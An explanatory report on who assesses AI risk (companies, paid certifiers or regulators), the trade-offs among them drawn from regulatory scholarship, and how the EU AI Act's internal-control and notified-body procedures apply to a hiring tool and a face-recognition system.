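# Self-Assessment and External Assessment in AI Risk Regulation

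## What does it mean to assess the risk of an AI system, and who can do it?

Assessing the risk of an AI system means working out what harm it could cause, how severe that harm would be and how likely it is. Companies and governments use the result to rank risks and decide whether any is large enough to call for action, such as repairing the system, restricting it or halting its release. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a statement by AI researchers from several countries, defines the task similarly and adds that the threshold for action is often measurable, such as a score on a test of the model.

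Any rule that requires an assessment must also specify who carries it out. The company that makes or uses the system can assess it (self-assessment), or a body outside the company can do so (external assessment). The outside body may be a private third-party assessor or a regulator, meaning a public authority with legal powers over the company. British policy documents call all this measuring, evaluating and reporting "assurance".

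### One hiring tool, three assessors

Suppose a software company sells a tool that reads job applications and ranks the applicants, and employers interview only the people near the top. The main worry is that the tool ranks women, older people or members of an ethnic minority below equally qualified applicants. It may also mishandle personal data or pick the wrong people.

A maker that assesses its own AI tool will probably start with a questionnaire. *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2023) examined sixteen AI risk assessment frameworks that governments, companies and non-profit groups had published by late 2022. Thirteen used questions or checklists, and the other three offered general guidance. Staff describe what the tool is for, where its data came from and whom it might hurt. The Canadian government's online version automatically turns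 the answers into an impact level, but most of the others rely on a person to judge the answers. Xia and colleagues warned that the outcome can then depend on that person's biases and experience. Four of the sixteen frameworks did not cover how to reduce the risks found.

The maker's managers receive an internal report, which they can act on at once by retraining the model or delaying a release, but they can also ignore it.

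A paid certifier works from a published standard. The standard might require the maker to test its tool's rankings for each sex and ethnic group and to keep the records. The certifier's staff read the records, question the engineers and may run their own test. *Types of assurance in AI and the role of standards* (2021), from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, then a British government advisory body, describes one such test. The tester submits two equally good CVs, one under a white British-sounding name and one under a South Asian-sounding name, and compares the results. If the tool meets the standard, the certifier issues a certificate, but the detailed findings normally go to the maker, who paid for them. Employers can refuse to buy a tool that has no certificate. The certifier can withhold or withdraw the certificate, but it cannot take the tool off the market unless the law makes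 certification a condition of sale.

A regulator starts from the law, such as discrimination or data protection law. Where a statute gives it the power, it can demand documents that the maker would rather keep private. It can also collect complaints from rejected applicants and find out how employers used the rankings, which the maker and the certifier may never learn. The regulator then issues a formal decision, sometimes with an order or a fine, which the maker can usually challenge in court.

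### Assessment, audit, certification, accreditation, licence

"Assessment" is the broadest of these words and covers everything in the example. Accounting Today's *The three ways to assess AI* reports that EY, an accounting firm that sells assessment services, chose the word for every way of inspecting AI systems because it is so broad.

An audit is narrower. It is a structured examination of evidence against stated criteria, and it ends in a report. The certifier's inspection of the hiring tool is an audit, and so is a review by the maker's own internal audit department if it uses stated criteria. An auditor's report may give an opinion on whether the tool meets the criteria, or it may only list the checks performed and their results. A buyer would be wrong to read such a list as confirmation that the tool has no problems.

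Certification is the third party's written statement that the hiring tool meets the standard. In accreditation, an authority examines the certifier and formally finds it competent and impartial. The authority does not assess the tool itself, so an accredited certifier can still be wrong about it.

A licence is government permission to do something that would otherwise be unlawful. In debates about AI, the word is used for two kinds of permission. An assessor licence would allow a certifier to work as an outside assessor, as in American proposals for licensed "independent verification organisations". A developer or model licence would allow a company to develop or release an AI model.

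People in the field use most of these words loosely. In *Assessing AI*, written for the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, Bogen (2025) noted that "audit" usually implies some independence, while what others call "evaluation" can involve nearly identical techniques. She advises asking what an exercise is for before asking what to call it. For example, "red-teaming", which means attacking a system on purpose to expose its faults, can refer to exercises that cannot replace each other. To discover unforeseen harms in the hiring tool, the maker would want a broad mix of people trying it freely in realistic conditions. To find out whether a particular safeguard holds, it would want a few specialists following a fixed protocol.

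### Model, product, process, organisation

The hiring tool probably contains parts from more than one company. Suppose its maker built it on a general-purpose language model, one that can handle many different tasks, rented from a larger developer. Someone assessing the *model* would send it test questions and record its responses. The results matter for every product that uses the model, but they don't show how the hiring tool behaves, because its maker has added instructions, scoring rules and data from employers. Assessing the *product* means running the whole tool on realistic job applications.

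An assessor can also examine the *management process*, including whether the maker tests each new version, logs complaints and names a person who must approve a release. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 covers such AI management systems. A company can meet the standard and still sell a biased tool, because orderly procedures make a bad product less likely but don't rule it out. Assessing the *whole organisation* also means examining who can overrule the safety staff, what the company rewards and whether bad news reaches the board.

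The categories in commercial use do not always separate these objects. EY's *AI assessments* (2025) divides assessments into governance assessments of internal structures, conformity assessments against laws and standards, and performance assessments against measures of quality. An audit of a management process against ISO/IEC 42001 is both a governance assessment and a conformity assessment. EY lists a poorly defined subject of evaluation as one of the things that can make an assessment ineffective.

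Who has a legal duty to assess risk depends on whether the law regulates a model or a system built from it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) points out that obligations on a model fall on its developer, while obligations on a system can reach the company that integrates or uses it. Of the 52 official definitions of general-purpose AI or its subtypes collected in the paper, half describe a model and four describe a system in the EU's sense. Most of the rest are unclear about which they mean, so they also leave unclear whether the hiring-tool company or its supplier must do the testing.

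### Five choices behind the three labels

"Self-assessment", "certification" and "regulation" sound like complete arrangements, but each label bundles together at least five decisions that lawmakers can take separately.

| Choice | Self-assessment | Certification by a third-party assessor | Assessment by a regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the criteria? | The company, or a law or standard that it applies to itself | Usually a standards body | The legislature and the regulator |
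| Who examines? | The company's staff | The certifier's staff | Officials, or experts they hire |
| Who appoints and pays? | The company | Usually the company | The state, from taxes or industry fees |
| Who sees the result? | The company, unless the law requires disclosure | The company sees the findings, the public sees the certificate | The regulator, and the public if it publishes |
| Who can stop the product? | The company | Nobody directly, unless sale depends on the certificate | The regulator, if a statute allows it |

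The entries describe typical cases, but real systems combine features from different columns. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates, for example, requires the financial firms it supervises to have qualified outsiders review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year, so a public authority sets the requirement and private assessors do the review. In the Dubai International Financial Centre, a business district with its own laws, the data protection commissioner accredits the bodies that certify AI systems. Schwab and colleagues, who describe both cases, found that independent checking in AI rules mostly came from financial supervision and data protection.

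The people who write a method for assessing AI risk need not be the ones who apply it. A company can fill in a government's questionnaire about its own product, and an outside auditor can test a product against rules that the company wrote. *A survey of artificial intelligence risk assessment methodologies* (EY and Trilateral Research, 2022), an early overview of the field for policymakers, classifies methods by who wrote them, covering legislators, international bodies, standards organisations, industry, civil society and academia. Xia and colleagues thought that its categories were comprehensive but that it offered little detailed analysis of concrete methods. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) reports that gaps remain.

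The line between self-assessment and external assessment is not sharp. In all sixteen frameworks that Xia and colleagues studied, the development team was assessed by someone who sets or enforces policy on responsible AI. The assessor could work inside or outside the company. A self-assessment can therefore put some distance between the people who built the tool and the people who judge it, though they all answer to the same chief executive. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *AI assurance* (2023) counts civil society groups and academics as third-party assessors, alongside commercial services.

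An outside assessor's independence depends heavily on the terms of the job. Bogen considers whether the company controls which systems are examined, what the assessor may ask about them, and how much of the findings becomes public. A certifier that the hiring-tool company chose, briefed and bound to secrecy would score poorly on all three. Bogen places verification by a "reasonably disinterested" party in the middle of her scale and reserves the top for people who face no limits on what they investigate or how they describe it. She also treats independence as separate from precision, so a narrow, exact test by the company's own engineers can still produce useful findings.

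Schwab and colleagues collected provisions on assessing large-scale risks, and fewer than a quarter of them require anyone to share the result with a named authority. The lack of this requirement is sometimes harmless, because in many cases the assessor is itself an authority. But when a company does the assessment and doesn't have to share it, officials may never see the findings.

Public bodies that assess AI systems do not always have the power to stop a product. The UK's AI Security Institute tests advanced models, but companies choose which models to submit and the institute cannot compel a change. Schwab and colleagues counted eleven jurisdictions with a public body for evaluating AI, and only the European Union's AI Office could act on its findings. Assessment by a government body is therefore not the same as regulation, and it may leave the final decision with the company, as self-assessment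 does.

### Following the rules, and having good enough rules

Suppose the hiring-tool company has a written policy to compare the rankings of men and women once a year and to retrain the model if the gap exceeds ten percentage points. An auditor can check whether the company ran the comparison, did the arithmetic correctly and retrained the model when the policy required it. These are questions of compliance, and two competent auditors ought to agree on the answers.

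Adequacy is about whether the policy itself is any good. Ten points may be far too generous, a yearly test may be useless for a tool that changes every month, and the policy ignores age and disability. A company can therefore pass the compliance audit while its tool discriminates against older applicants. The same problem arises in regulating frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Many of them publish a frontier AI framework, a document on how they find and reduce catastrophic risks. An auditor can confirm that a developer followed its framework without assessing whether the framework is strict enough.

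CDEI made a similar distinction in 2021 between "compliance assurance", which compares a system with an existing standard, and "risk assurance", which is an open-ended inquiry into how the system works and what harm it could do. Certification is a form of compliance assurance, while impact assessments and red-teaming are forms of risk assurance. The paired-CV test is also risk assurance when no standard defines a pass. CDEI complained that people kept using each kind of tool for the other's purpose.

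It also held that independent third parties are essential for compliance assurance but optional for risk assurance, where the person in charge has to exercise judgement and outsiders mainly contribute expertise. That is reasonable advice for a company managing its own risks, since its engineers know the product best, but it is much less persuasive when the public has to rely on the result. Assessing adequacy requires more judgement than assessing compliance, so a company's commercial interest can influence the result more.

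Outside assessors face their own difficulty because compliance checks need a definite standard. CDEI named the lack of commonly accepted standards as a main barrier, and the problem remained in 2026. Schwab and colleagues found that most of the official texts in their collection that call for a test, such as safety testing, do not set a threshold, a benchmark or a condition for failure. An auditor working from such a text can confirm that a test took place, but deciding whether the result was good enough is a judgement of adequacy, not a compliance check.

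### How common self-assessment is

The same study offers the broadest available count of AI assessment provisions by who carries out the assessment. Written mostly by members of the AI Governance Taskforce at the non-profit Arcadia Impact, it covers twenty jurisdictions that matter for AI policy but host no frontier developer, including the EU, the UK, Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya. It identifies 136 provisions on evaluating AI or verifying claims about it. Ninety of them, about two-thirds, provide for self-assessment, and thirty allow assessment by an independent third party. Some texts offer a choice, so the two groups overlap and the figures cannot be added together or treated as separate shares of the total.

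The counting rules matter here. The researchers generally made one record for each section of a legal or policy document and noted whether the evaluator was the assessed party itself, an independent third party, an authority or someone else. A paragraph of voluntary guidance therefore counts as much as an article of a statute, and governments that write long documents weigh more. Australia supplied 25 of the provisions, thirteen of them from the state of New South Wales alone. The collection includes bills that no parliament has passed. Only six of the 136 provisions are binding law, and by the authors' count just two of those place an evaluation duty on the company that built the model: one in the EU's AI Act and one in South Korea's framework law. (Their abstract credits the EU alone, which does not fit their own account of Korea.)

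The study is also limited to general-purpose AI, so it would normally exclude a law covering all hiring software, including the EU rules that let the makers of most such tools do their own assessments. The authors deliberately chose which jurisdictions to include, leaving out the United States and China, and they warn against generalising from their selection. They recorded what documents require but did not observe what companies do.

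Within those limits, it is fairly clear that when governments outside the two leading AI powers specify who should evaluate general-purpose AI, they most often name the company that builds or uses it. Independent assessors tend to come in late, at certification or conformity assessment, after the developer has made the main design decisions.

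## What are the trade-offs between self-assessment, certification and assessment by a regulator?

The company that builds an AI system usually knows more about it than anyone else. This is the main argument for letting the company assess the system, but it also makes its assessment hard for outsiders to check.

### Self-assessment

Some of the best descriptions of what a company's own inspectors can do come from the drug industry. Braithwaite (1982), in *Enforced Self-Regulation*, compared two kinds of inspection at one Australian subsidiary of an American firm. The firm's compliance staff arrived unannounced twice a year, usually in a group of three, and stayed for more than a week. The government health department sent one inspector for one day a year, and employees knew in advance. Company inspectors could also use methods unavailable to officials. For example, one manager slipped understrength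 samples into his laboratory's work to see whether the staff would report them. These were favourable cases, because the drug companies with such compliance groups were the more reputable ones.

Insiders have a similar advantage with AI. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) argues that AI tools vary so much and change so fast that a regulator cannot write one set of technical rules to fit them all. For instance, a ban on using race as an input will not stop a model from discriminating if it learns to use postcodes as a proxy for race. The engineers who built a hiring tool can check for such proxies and repeat the test after every update, at little cost and without first briefing an outsider.

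A company that is more capable of checking itself is not necessarily more willing to do it. Braithwaite thought that voluntary programmes would stop violations that cost the company money or cost nothing to fix, but that managers would commonly ignore expensive recommendations. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, see the same conflict at frontier developers, where safety teams can come under pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early to meet a release date. They add that close-knit teams tend to talk themselves out of their doubts, so a self-assessment can be too lenient even when nobody intends it.

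A written record of a risk can also hurt the company that wrote it. If engineers note that the hiring tool probably ranks older applicants too low, and managers release it anyway, a rejected applicant's lawyer may use the note as evidence against the company. The company may therefore find it safer not to test the tool for age bias.

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, give a numerical example of a related problem. Suppose a study has a one-in-ten chance of finding a change that saves a firm $1 million. The expected gain is $100,000, so the study is worth doing if it costs less than that. Now suppose the regulator can force the firm to act on what it finds, and the study also has a one-in-ten chance of finding a measure that helps only the public and costs the firm $2 million. The expected gain becomes an expected loss of $100,000, so the firm is better off not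 doing the study.

Defenders of self-assessment reply that the law can supply the missing motive while still leaving the assessment to insiders. Enforced self-regulation and management-based regulation, explained below, are two ways to do this.

### Certification

An outside certifier has no stake in the release date. It can employ specialists whom a small company could not afford, and it sees many companies, so it can compare them and spread good practice among them. Its certificate also spares each buyer from investigating the product alone. Brundage and colleagues argue that without credible audits, careless developers can make the same safety claims as careful ones while spending less on safety.

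The paper's evidence that outside testing finds faults includes tests by the British and American governments' AI institutes, which found problems that developers fixed before release. These results support outside testing in general, but not specifically testing by private certifiers whom the company pays. Several of the paper's many authors also work for organisations that test or audit AI.

The main objection to certification is that certifiers depend on their clients. A company that expects a harsh report can hire a different certifier next time, and researchers have measured this effect in other industries. According to Brundage and colleagues, independent assessors often have the credibility that a company's own statements lack, but they cannot see enough of the inside information behind those statements. Developers that give assessors access usually do so under a private contract,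 and can influence the timing, the scope and what the assessors publish.

Supporters of certification answer that both problems can be remedied by giving auditors deep access under confidentiality and by adopting rules that loosen their financial tie to the companies they audit. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, with each level requiring more access and effort from the auditor. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. They concede that the top two levels are not yet feasible, so for now even a good audit of a frontier developer depends partly on trusting what the developer says.

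### Assessment by a regulator

A regulator has no clients to lose, and it can use its legal powers to inspect companies that would never volunteer for an audit. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) generally favour giving companies a large role, but they consider direct inspection necessary for firms too small to run an independent compliance unit and for operators who deliberately work at the edge of the law. They also prefer it where inspectors do the most good by spreading ideas between firms, as in nursing homes.

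The usual objection to assessment by a regulator is that regulators have too few staff, and that those staff lack expertise. In 1969 the American securities regulator inspected 5.5% of the dealers who did not belong to the industry's own association, while the association had inspected 45% of its members the year before. The US Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat plant it supervised, but Coglianese and Lazer cite a 2002 government audit which found that they typically lacked the expertise to judge the plants' plans for controlling microbes. These problems are harder for AI regulators because the product can change between inspections.

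Regulators can also fall under the influence of the companies they oversee, which scholars call capture. Ayres and Braithwaite argued that the friendly, long-running contact that makes cooperation possible also makes capture and corruption more likely. According to Coglianese and Lazer, vague rules increase this risk because an inspector can settle every ambiguity in the company's favour.

Ayres and Braithwaite offered two replies. The first was to give unions, consumer groups and similar bodies a place in the process, so that regulator and company never negotiate alone. The second was to have the regulator begin with persuasion and escalate only when a company fails to respond, which saves scarce staff for the worst cases. Escalation works only if companies believe the regulator will use its most severe penalties.

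### Enforced self-regulation

Braithwaite proposed enforced self-regulation in 1982, and he and Ayres revised it ten years later. Under this model, the company writes its own rules, the state approves them, and breaking them is then an offence.

Under this scheme, the hiring tool's maker would draft rules on how it will test the tool's rankings. The regulator would compare the draft with minimum standards set by the legislature, hear comments from groups such as unions, and approve the rules or send them back. An internal compliance group would then enforce them. If managers overruled the group, its director would have to report this to the regulator, and failing to do so would be a crime. Officials would spend most of their time checking that the group is independent and tough, but they would still make some inspections themselves and prosecute companies that undermine the group.

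The authors expected tailored rules to be shorter and simpler than general ones, and so easier to enforce. They did not expect approving them to overwhelm the regulator. American coal mines already had to submit safety plans, and officials could deal with most of them in a couple of person-days, although an innovative plan might take thirty. About 90% of the dust-control plans were just agency questionnaires that the company had filled in. This suggests that approval need not take much staff time, but also that most companies did little tailoring.

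The scheme has several conditions:

- The company must be large enough to support an independent compliance group.
- The legislature must set minimum standards that officials cannot bargain away. Braithwaite wanted a single national limit on coal dust, for example, because he thought local deals on it too dangerous.
- The regulator must be able to audit the compliance group and punish the company.

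Readers of Braithwaite's early drafts worried most about the compliance group's independence. He answered that he had seen such groups win arguments against executives who put profit ahead of safety, but he admitted that managers could still retaliate through budgets, travel approvals and office space. Company lawyers would also spend more time on the rules than any official, which could let them create loopholes. His only defence was that complicated general laws have loopholes too. Loopholes are a particularly serious problem for AI because official texts seldom say what test result is good enough, so an official who must approve a company's rules has little to compare them with.

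### Management-based regulation

Coglianese and Lazer divide a company's work into three stages (planning, acting and output) and classify regulation by the stage it targets. A *technology-based* rule prescribes equipment or methods. A *performance-based* rule sets a result, such as a limit on emissions. A *management-based* rule requires the company to identify its risks and plan how to control them, and usually to keep records, but lets the company choose the controls.

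They recommend the management-based approach when companies differ so much, or change so quickly, that no single method suits them all, and the regulator also cannot measure the harmful output at a reasonable cost. If companies were alike, the regulator could prescribe the method, and if it could measure the harm cheaply, it could set a limit. Coglianese and Crum argue that AI in general meets both conditions, though they accept ordinary performance tests for narrow uses such as automatic braking in cars.

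The state must also decide how much to require of companies. In Coglianese and Lazer's model, *C* is what planning costs the company and *M* is what it gains or loses by carrying out the plan. The company learns *M* only after planning, so it must use an expected value, *E(M)*, to decide whether to plan.

| Is planning worthwhile for the company? | Is carrying out the plan worthwhile? | What must the state enforce? |
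|---|---|---|
| Yes: *E(M)* is greater than *C* | Yes: *M* is positive | Nothing |
| No: *E(M)* is less than *C* | Yes: *M* is positive | Planning |
| Yes: *E(M)* is greater than *C* | No: *M* is negative | Carrying out the plan |
| No: *E(M)* is less than *C* | No: *M* is negative | Both |

A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals relies on the second case. It requires firms to plan how to use less of these chemicals, but not to follow the plan. In one survey, about 80% of facilities said they had carried out at least some of the projects they had identified, but this is weak evidence of how much pollution they prevented. Coglianese and Lazer thought the last case was the most common. It is also the hardest to police, because officials have to judge both the quality of the plan and whether the company followed it. If they can't, the company will choose the plan that costs it least.

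Coglianese and Crum cite studies that found lower levels of toxic air pollution in American states with planning laws, and fewer foodborne illnesses after planning rules for food safety took effect. So the approach can work, but pollution and illnesses can be measured afterwards, while many harms from AI are harder to trace.

*Regulatory Markets* (2023) places almost all Western AI regulation so far in the management-based category and treats "enforced self-regulation" as another name for it. The two overlap heavily, but the difference matters for accountability. Under Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, the company's own rules acquire the force of law, while under management-based regulation they may remain a private plan, as in Massachusetts, where the public cannot read it.

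### Kaminski's four models

*Regulating the Risks of AI* (Kaminski, 2023) distinguishes four models of risk regulation that lawmakers have drawn on for AI, often without saying which they had in mind. The models differ in who can see and challenge an assessment.

The *quantitative* model developed in American government agencies between the 1960s and the 1980s. Before regulating a harm, officials measure it and typically weigh costs against benefits. The agency can then defend its decision with figures, but it tends to leave out harms that are hard to count, such as unfair treatment.

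In the *democratic oversight* model, the assessment is for the public. The US National Environmental Policy Act requires an environmental impact statement before a project begins, and publication is one of the law's main purposes. Critics complain that the law requires disclosure without forbidding anything, and that the assessment happens only once.

In the third model, a regulator *allocates enforcement by risk*. It decides how much risk to tolerate, scores companies or activities, and sends its inspectors where the scores are highest. Companies answer to the regulator rather than directly to the public. This approach spread from Britain after the Hampton Report of 2005, a government review of inspections. Kaminski considered the draft EU AI Act clearly derived from this model.

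In *enterprise risk management*, companies manage their own risks, sometimes with official guidance, and accountability is mostly internal. The process continues after release, unlike an environmental impact statement, and relies on a culture in which staff can challenge managers.

These models can interfere with each other. Staff who expect the public to read their assessment may write down less, so publication can weaken the internal process. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a 2022 American bill, proposed a compromise in which the Federal Trade Commission would publish an annual report and selected extracts while companies kept their full assessments private. Kaminski found that most AI rules and proposals followed either enterprise risk management or a light version of the British model. Much of the work would therefore stay inside the company, and she doubted that companies would protect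 the public under those conditions.

### What it takes to deter a company or an auditor

Whichever model lawmakers choose, a company may still compare the cost of a proper assessment with the penalty for skipping it. The following examples use invented figures.

Suppose a company can save €400,000 by skimping on an assessment and would pay a €15 million fine if the regulator caught it. The expected fine, which is €15 million multiplied by the chance of getting caught, exceeds the saving only if that chance is above about 2.7% (€400,000 ÷ €15 million).

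Suppose a company could save €400,000 by skimping on its assessment and would be fined €15 million if caught. The fine would outweigh the saving only if the chance of being caught exceeded about 2.7%. A regulator that inspected 5.5% of companies a year and recognised half of the skimped assessments would catch 2.75% of offenders, barely enough to deter the company. If the company expected a fine of only €1 million, the chance would have to exceed 40%. Stricter rules could also raise the threshold by making skimping more profitable. If the saving rose to €1.2 million and the fine stayed at €15 million, the threshold would be 8%. Braithwaite used this logic, which he took from the economists Viscusi and Zeckhauser, to argue that beyond some point a tougher standard can lower overall performance because more firms decide to risk the penalty.

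Suppose an auditor expects to lose €1 million in future fees by reporting honestly. If a false report has a 5% chance of discovery, only a penalty above €20 million (1,000,000 ÷ 0.05) makes honesty cheaper. Many audit firms could not pay that much. If a firm had only €5 million to lose, the chance of discovery would have to exceed 20% for honesty to be cheaper, however large a fine the law allowed.

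The sums leave out several things that matter:

- **Reputation.** A scandal could cost the auditor its other clients, which lowers the penalty needed. But a name for leniency may attract clients while nothing goes wrong.
- **Conscience.** Some people report honestly at a loss. Braithwaite found that compliance staff in drug companies generally took professional pride in finding problems.
- **Honest error.** A fine cannot deter a mistake that nobody knows they are making, and a very large one may drive careful auditors out of the business.

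There is also the question of who inside the company pays. The manager who saved the €400,000 may have left before the fine arrives.

### Who answers for an approved system

Suppose the hiring tool passes its assessment and later turns out to have ranked older applicants too low. If the maker assessed it, the managers responsible answer to the company's owners. A certifier answers to its client and, if it is accredited, to its accreditor. A regulator answers to the courts and to politicians whom voters can remove. Holding a regulator to account this way is slow, but it is the only one of the three that ultimately answers to the public. Ayres and Braithwaite claimed that enforced self-regulation has some of this advantage, because an elected government could veto the company's rules.

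Rejected applicants may be able to sue the maker or the employer under discrimination law. Suing the certifier is usually harder because its contract is with the maker, and many countries restrict claims against regulators. Kaminski points out that risk regulation typically does not compensate the people it fails to protect. Certification may even weaken the applicants' case. Brundage and colleagues list as a benefit of audits that companies can use them in court as evidence of reasonable care, and a company could use a mistaken audit in the same way.

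How much applicants can learn about an assessment also depends on who does it. EU data protection law requires companies to assess risky uses of personal data but doesn't require them to publish the result. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors give the full report to the company's board, and sometimes to regulators, and a summary or edited version to everyone else. A regulator's formal decision is more likely to be public, though the evidence behind it may stay confidential.

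Blame becomes harder to assign as more parties approve the tool. The maker can point to the certificate, the certifier to the information that the maker supplied, and the regulator to both. Under self-assessment, the company can't shift blame to an outside assessor, provided that someone discovers the harm. Braithwaite described a practice at some American drug companies that kept responsibility clear even inside a large organisation. The head of quality control signed a written decision on every batch, and only the company's president could overrule it, also in writing. Lawmakers could require the same signatures before an AI system is released, whoever assesses it.

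## When does the EU AI Act let companies assess themselves?

Under the EU AI Act, a company that makes a tool for ranking job applicants will do its own check of the tool, sign a declaration that it meets the law's requirements, and then sell it anywhere in the EU without needing an outside assessment. The same applies to most uses the Act lists as high-risk. The Act requires outside assessment before sale mainly for biometric systems such as face recognition, while there are no official technical standards for them, and for AI in products such as gas boilers that needed an outside check anyway.

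The Act became law in 2024. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, changed several of its assessment rules and postponed the date from which companies must follow them. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up edition of the Act, shows how the old and new wording fit together. The Act uses "provider" for the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name, and "deployer" for an organisation that uses the system.

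### Which systems need an assessment

A conformity assessment is the EU procedure for showing that a product meets legal requirements before sale. A provider needs one only if its system is high-risk, and a system can be classed as high-risk in two ways.

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. The first is by having a use listed in Annex III. Point 1 covers biometric systems, which identify people at a distance from their faces or other physical features, sort them into categories or infer their emotions. Points 2 to 8 cover critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, policing, migration and the courts. The second is by being a safety component of a product, such as a lift, that EU law already requires a third party to assess. General-purpose models have separate obligations, and the procedures below do not apply to them.

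The requirements are in Articles 8 to 15. The provider must manage the system's risks throughout its life, examine the training data for bias, write technical documentation, and design the system to keep logs, allow human oversight, and be suitably accurate and secure. These articles set no minimum scores. Under Article 9, the provider must test the system against metrics and thresholds that it has set in advance to suit the system's purpose. The remaining risk must be one that "is judged to be acceptable", but the article does not specify who makes that judgment. The maker of the hiring tool would therefore decide how large a gap between the rankings of men and women to tolerate, unless a technical standard or discrimination law set the limit.

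### Internal control

Providers of systems under points 2 to 8 of Annex III, which include the hiring tool, must use internal control. Annex VI describes the procedure in a few lines. The provider:

1. verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17, which calls for written procedures on matters such as design, testing, data and incident reporting;
2. examines the technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the requirements;
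3. verifies that its development process, and its arrangements for monitoring the system after sale, match the documentation.

Most of the Annex VI assessment consists of checking that the documentation complies with the law and that the company's practice matches the documentation. The documentation should contain test results, but Annex VI does not require a new test, nor does it require the assessors to be independent of the people who built the system. Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, by contrast, depended on an independent compliance group inside the company.

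The provider then draws up an EU declaration of conformity. The declaration identifies the system, lists any harmonised standards the provider followed, and gives the name and function of the person who signed it. It must include a statement that the provider issues it under its sole responsibility. The provider keeps the declaration for ten years, gives a copy to national authorities on request, and puts the CE mark on the system, as manufacturers do with toys and electrical goods.

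The signature is a little like the signed batch decisions Braithwaite described at American drug companies, except that the Act lets the company choose who signs.

### Assessment by a notified body

Under the alternative in Annex VII, the provider applies to a notified body of its choice. The notified body assesses the quality management system and decides whether to approve it. It also examines the AI system's technical documentation. Where relevant, it gets full access to the provider's training and testing data, and it can demand further tests or run its own. It may examine the trained model and its parameters only if all other reasonable checks have proved insufficient, and it must give reasons for the request.

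If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate. If it fails because of its training data, the provider has to retrain it before applying again. Even with a certificate, the provider signs the declaration of conformity and remains responsible for the system. The notified body's identification number appears next to the CE mark, so a buyer can tell whether an outside body was involved.

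| | Internal control (Annex VI) | Notified body (Annex VII) |
|---|---|---|
| Who examines the quality management system and the documentation? | The provider | The notified body |
| Who tests the AI system? | The provider | The provider, and the notified body if it is not satisfied |
| What document results? | The provider's declaration | A certificate and the provider's declaration |
| How long does it last? | No fixed term | At most four years for Annex III systems and five for AI in products, renewable after reassessment |
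| Who checks afterwards? | The provider, through its own monitoring | The notified body as well, through periodic audits |
| Who decides whether a change needs a new assessment? | The provider | The notified body |

The last row matters because AI systems change often. Under both procedures, a provider needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. If the hiring tool's maker plans monthly retraining from the start and documents the expected changes, it can retrain the tool without a new assessment. A provider that uses a notified body has to report any intended change that could affect compliance and wait for the body's decision, while a provider under internal control makes that decision alone.

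Annex VII also offers some protection against providers shopping around for a lenient assessor. The provider must declare in writing that it has not made the same application to another notified body, and a body that refuses or withdraws a certificate must tell the other notified bodies. But the provider still chooses, and has a commercial contract with, the body that assesses it.

### How standards can remove the outside assessor

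A harmonised standard translates the Act's general requirements into technical instructions. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC write it at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal publishes a reference to the standard, a system that follows it is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. Following the standard is voluntary, and a provider can try to prove compliance another way.

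For biometric systems, standards also affect who does the assessment. A provider that has applied harmonised standards to show compliance can choose between internal control and a notified body. If no standards exist, or if the provider has followed only part of them, it must use a notified body. It must also use one for any part of a standard that the Official Journal published with a restriction. The Commission can adopt "common specifications" as a substitute when the standards organisations refuse a request, miss the deadline or produce inadequate standards. Providers that apply these specifications get the same choice.

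The Commission requested the standards in May 2023. In July 2026, *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026), a study by staff of Germany's national accreditation body, reported that development of the standards was still pending. The Digital Omnibus, adopted that month, gave the late standards as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

So compulsory outside assessment of biometric systems will probably become less common as the standards are published. This change is easier to defend if a standard specifies exact tests and pass marks, because the provider's staff then have less to decide and an authority can later repeat the tests. A standard that mainly prescribes procedures would leave the provider to judge whether the results were good enough, with no outsider involved before sale.

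### The hiring tool and a face-recognition system

Article 43(2) requires the maker of the hiring tool to assess it through internal control, with no alternative. The maker may buy a private certificate to reassure its customers, but this does not replace its own assessment. Before selling the tool, the maker must register in an EU database and enter the tool's purpose, a basic description of its data and logic, the instructions for use and a copy of its declaration that the tool is lawful. The technical documentation and detailed test records stay with the company. A rejected applicant could therefore look up the tool and read the declaration, but could not check the evidence for it.

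Suppose another company sells a face-recognition system that compares stadium visitors with a list of banned fans. This is remote biometric identification, under point 1 of Annex III. The company must go to a notified body until harmonised standards or common specifications exist. After that, it can choose internal control if it follows them. Annex III does not cover a phone that unlocks when it recognises its owner, because confirming that someone is who they claim to be counts as "biometric verification".

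If a company intends its system for police forces or immigration authorities and the notified-body procedure applies, the market surveillance authority, a public body, acts as the notified body. Police also need permission from a judge or an independent authority each time they want to use live face recognition in public places. The judge or authority decides whether the use is necessary and proportionate, which cannot be determined by a product assessment.

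The amendments also made the Commission's AI Office generally responsible for any third-party assessment of some biometric systems, if the company builds them on its own general-purpose model or into a very large online platform. The Commission must delegate the work to a notified body, which acts on its behalf, but the Commission can end the delegation immediately if the body performs badly. The company still pays the notified body directly, but the Commission appoints it.

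### AI inside a regulated product

Suppose a boiler maker uses an AI system to monitor the flame and shut off the gas when it detects a problem. The system is a safety component because its purpose is to prevent harm. Software that only adjusts the heating for comfort normally isn't a safety component, although under the 2026 text it counts as one if its failure would endanger health and safety.

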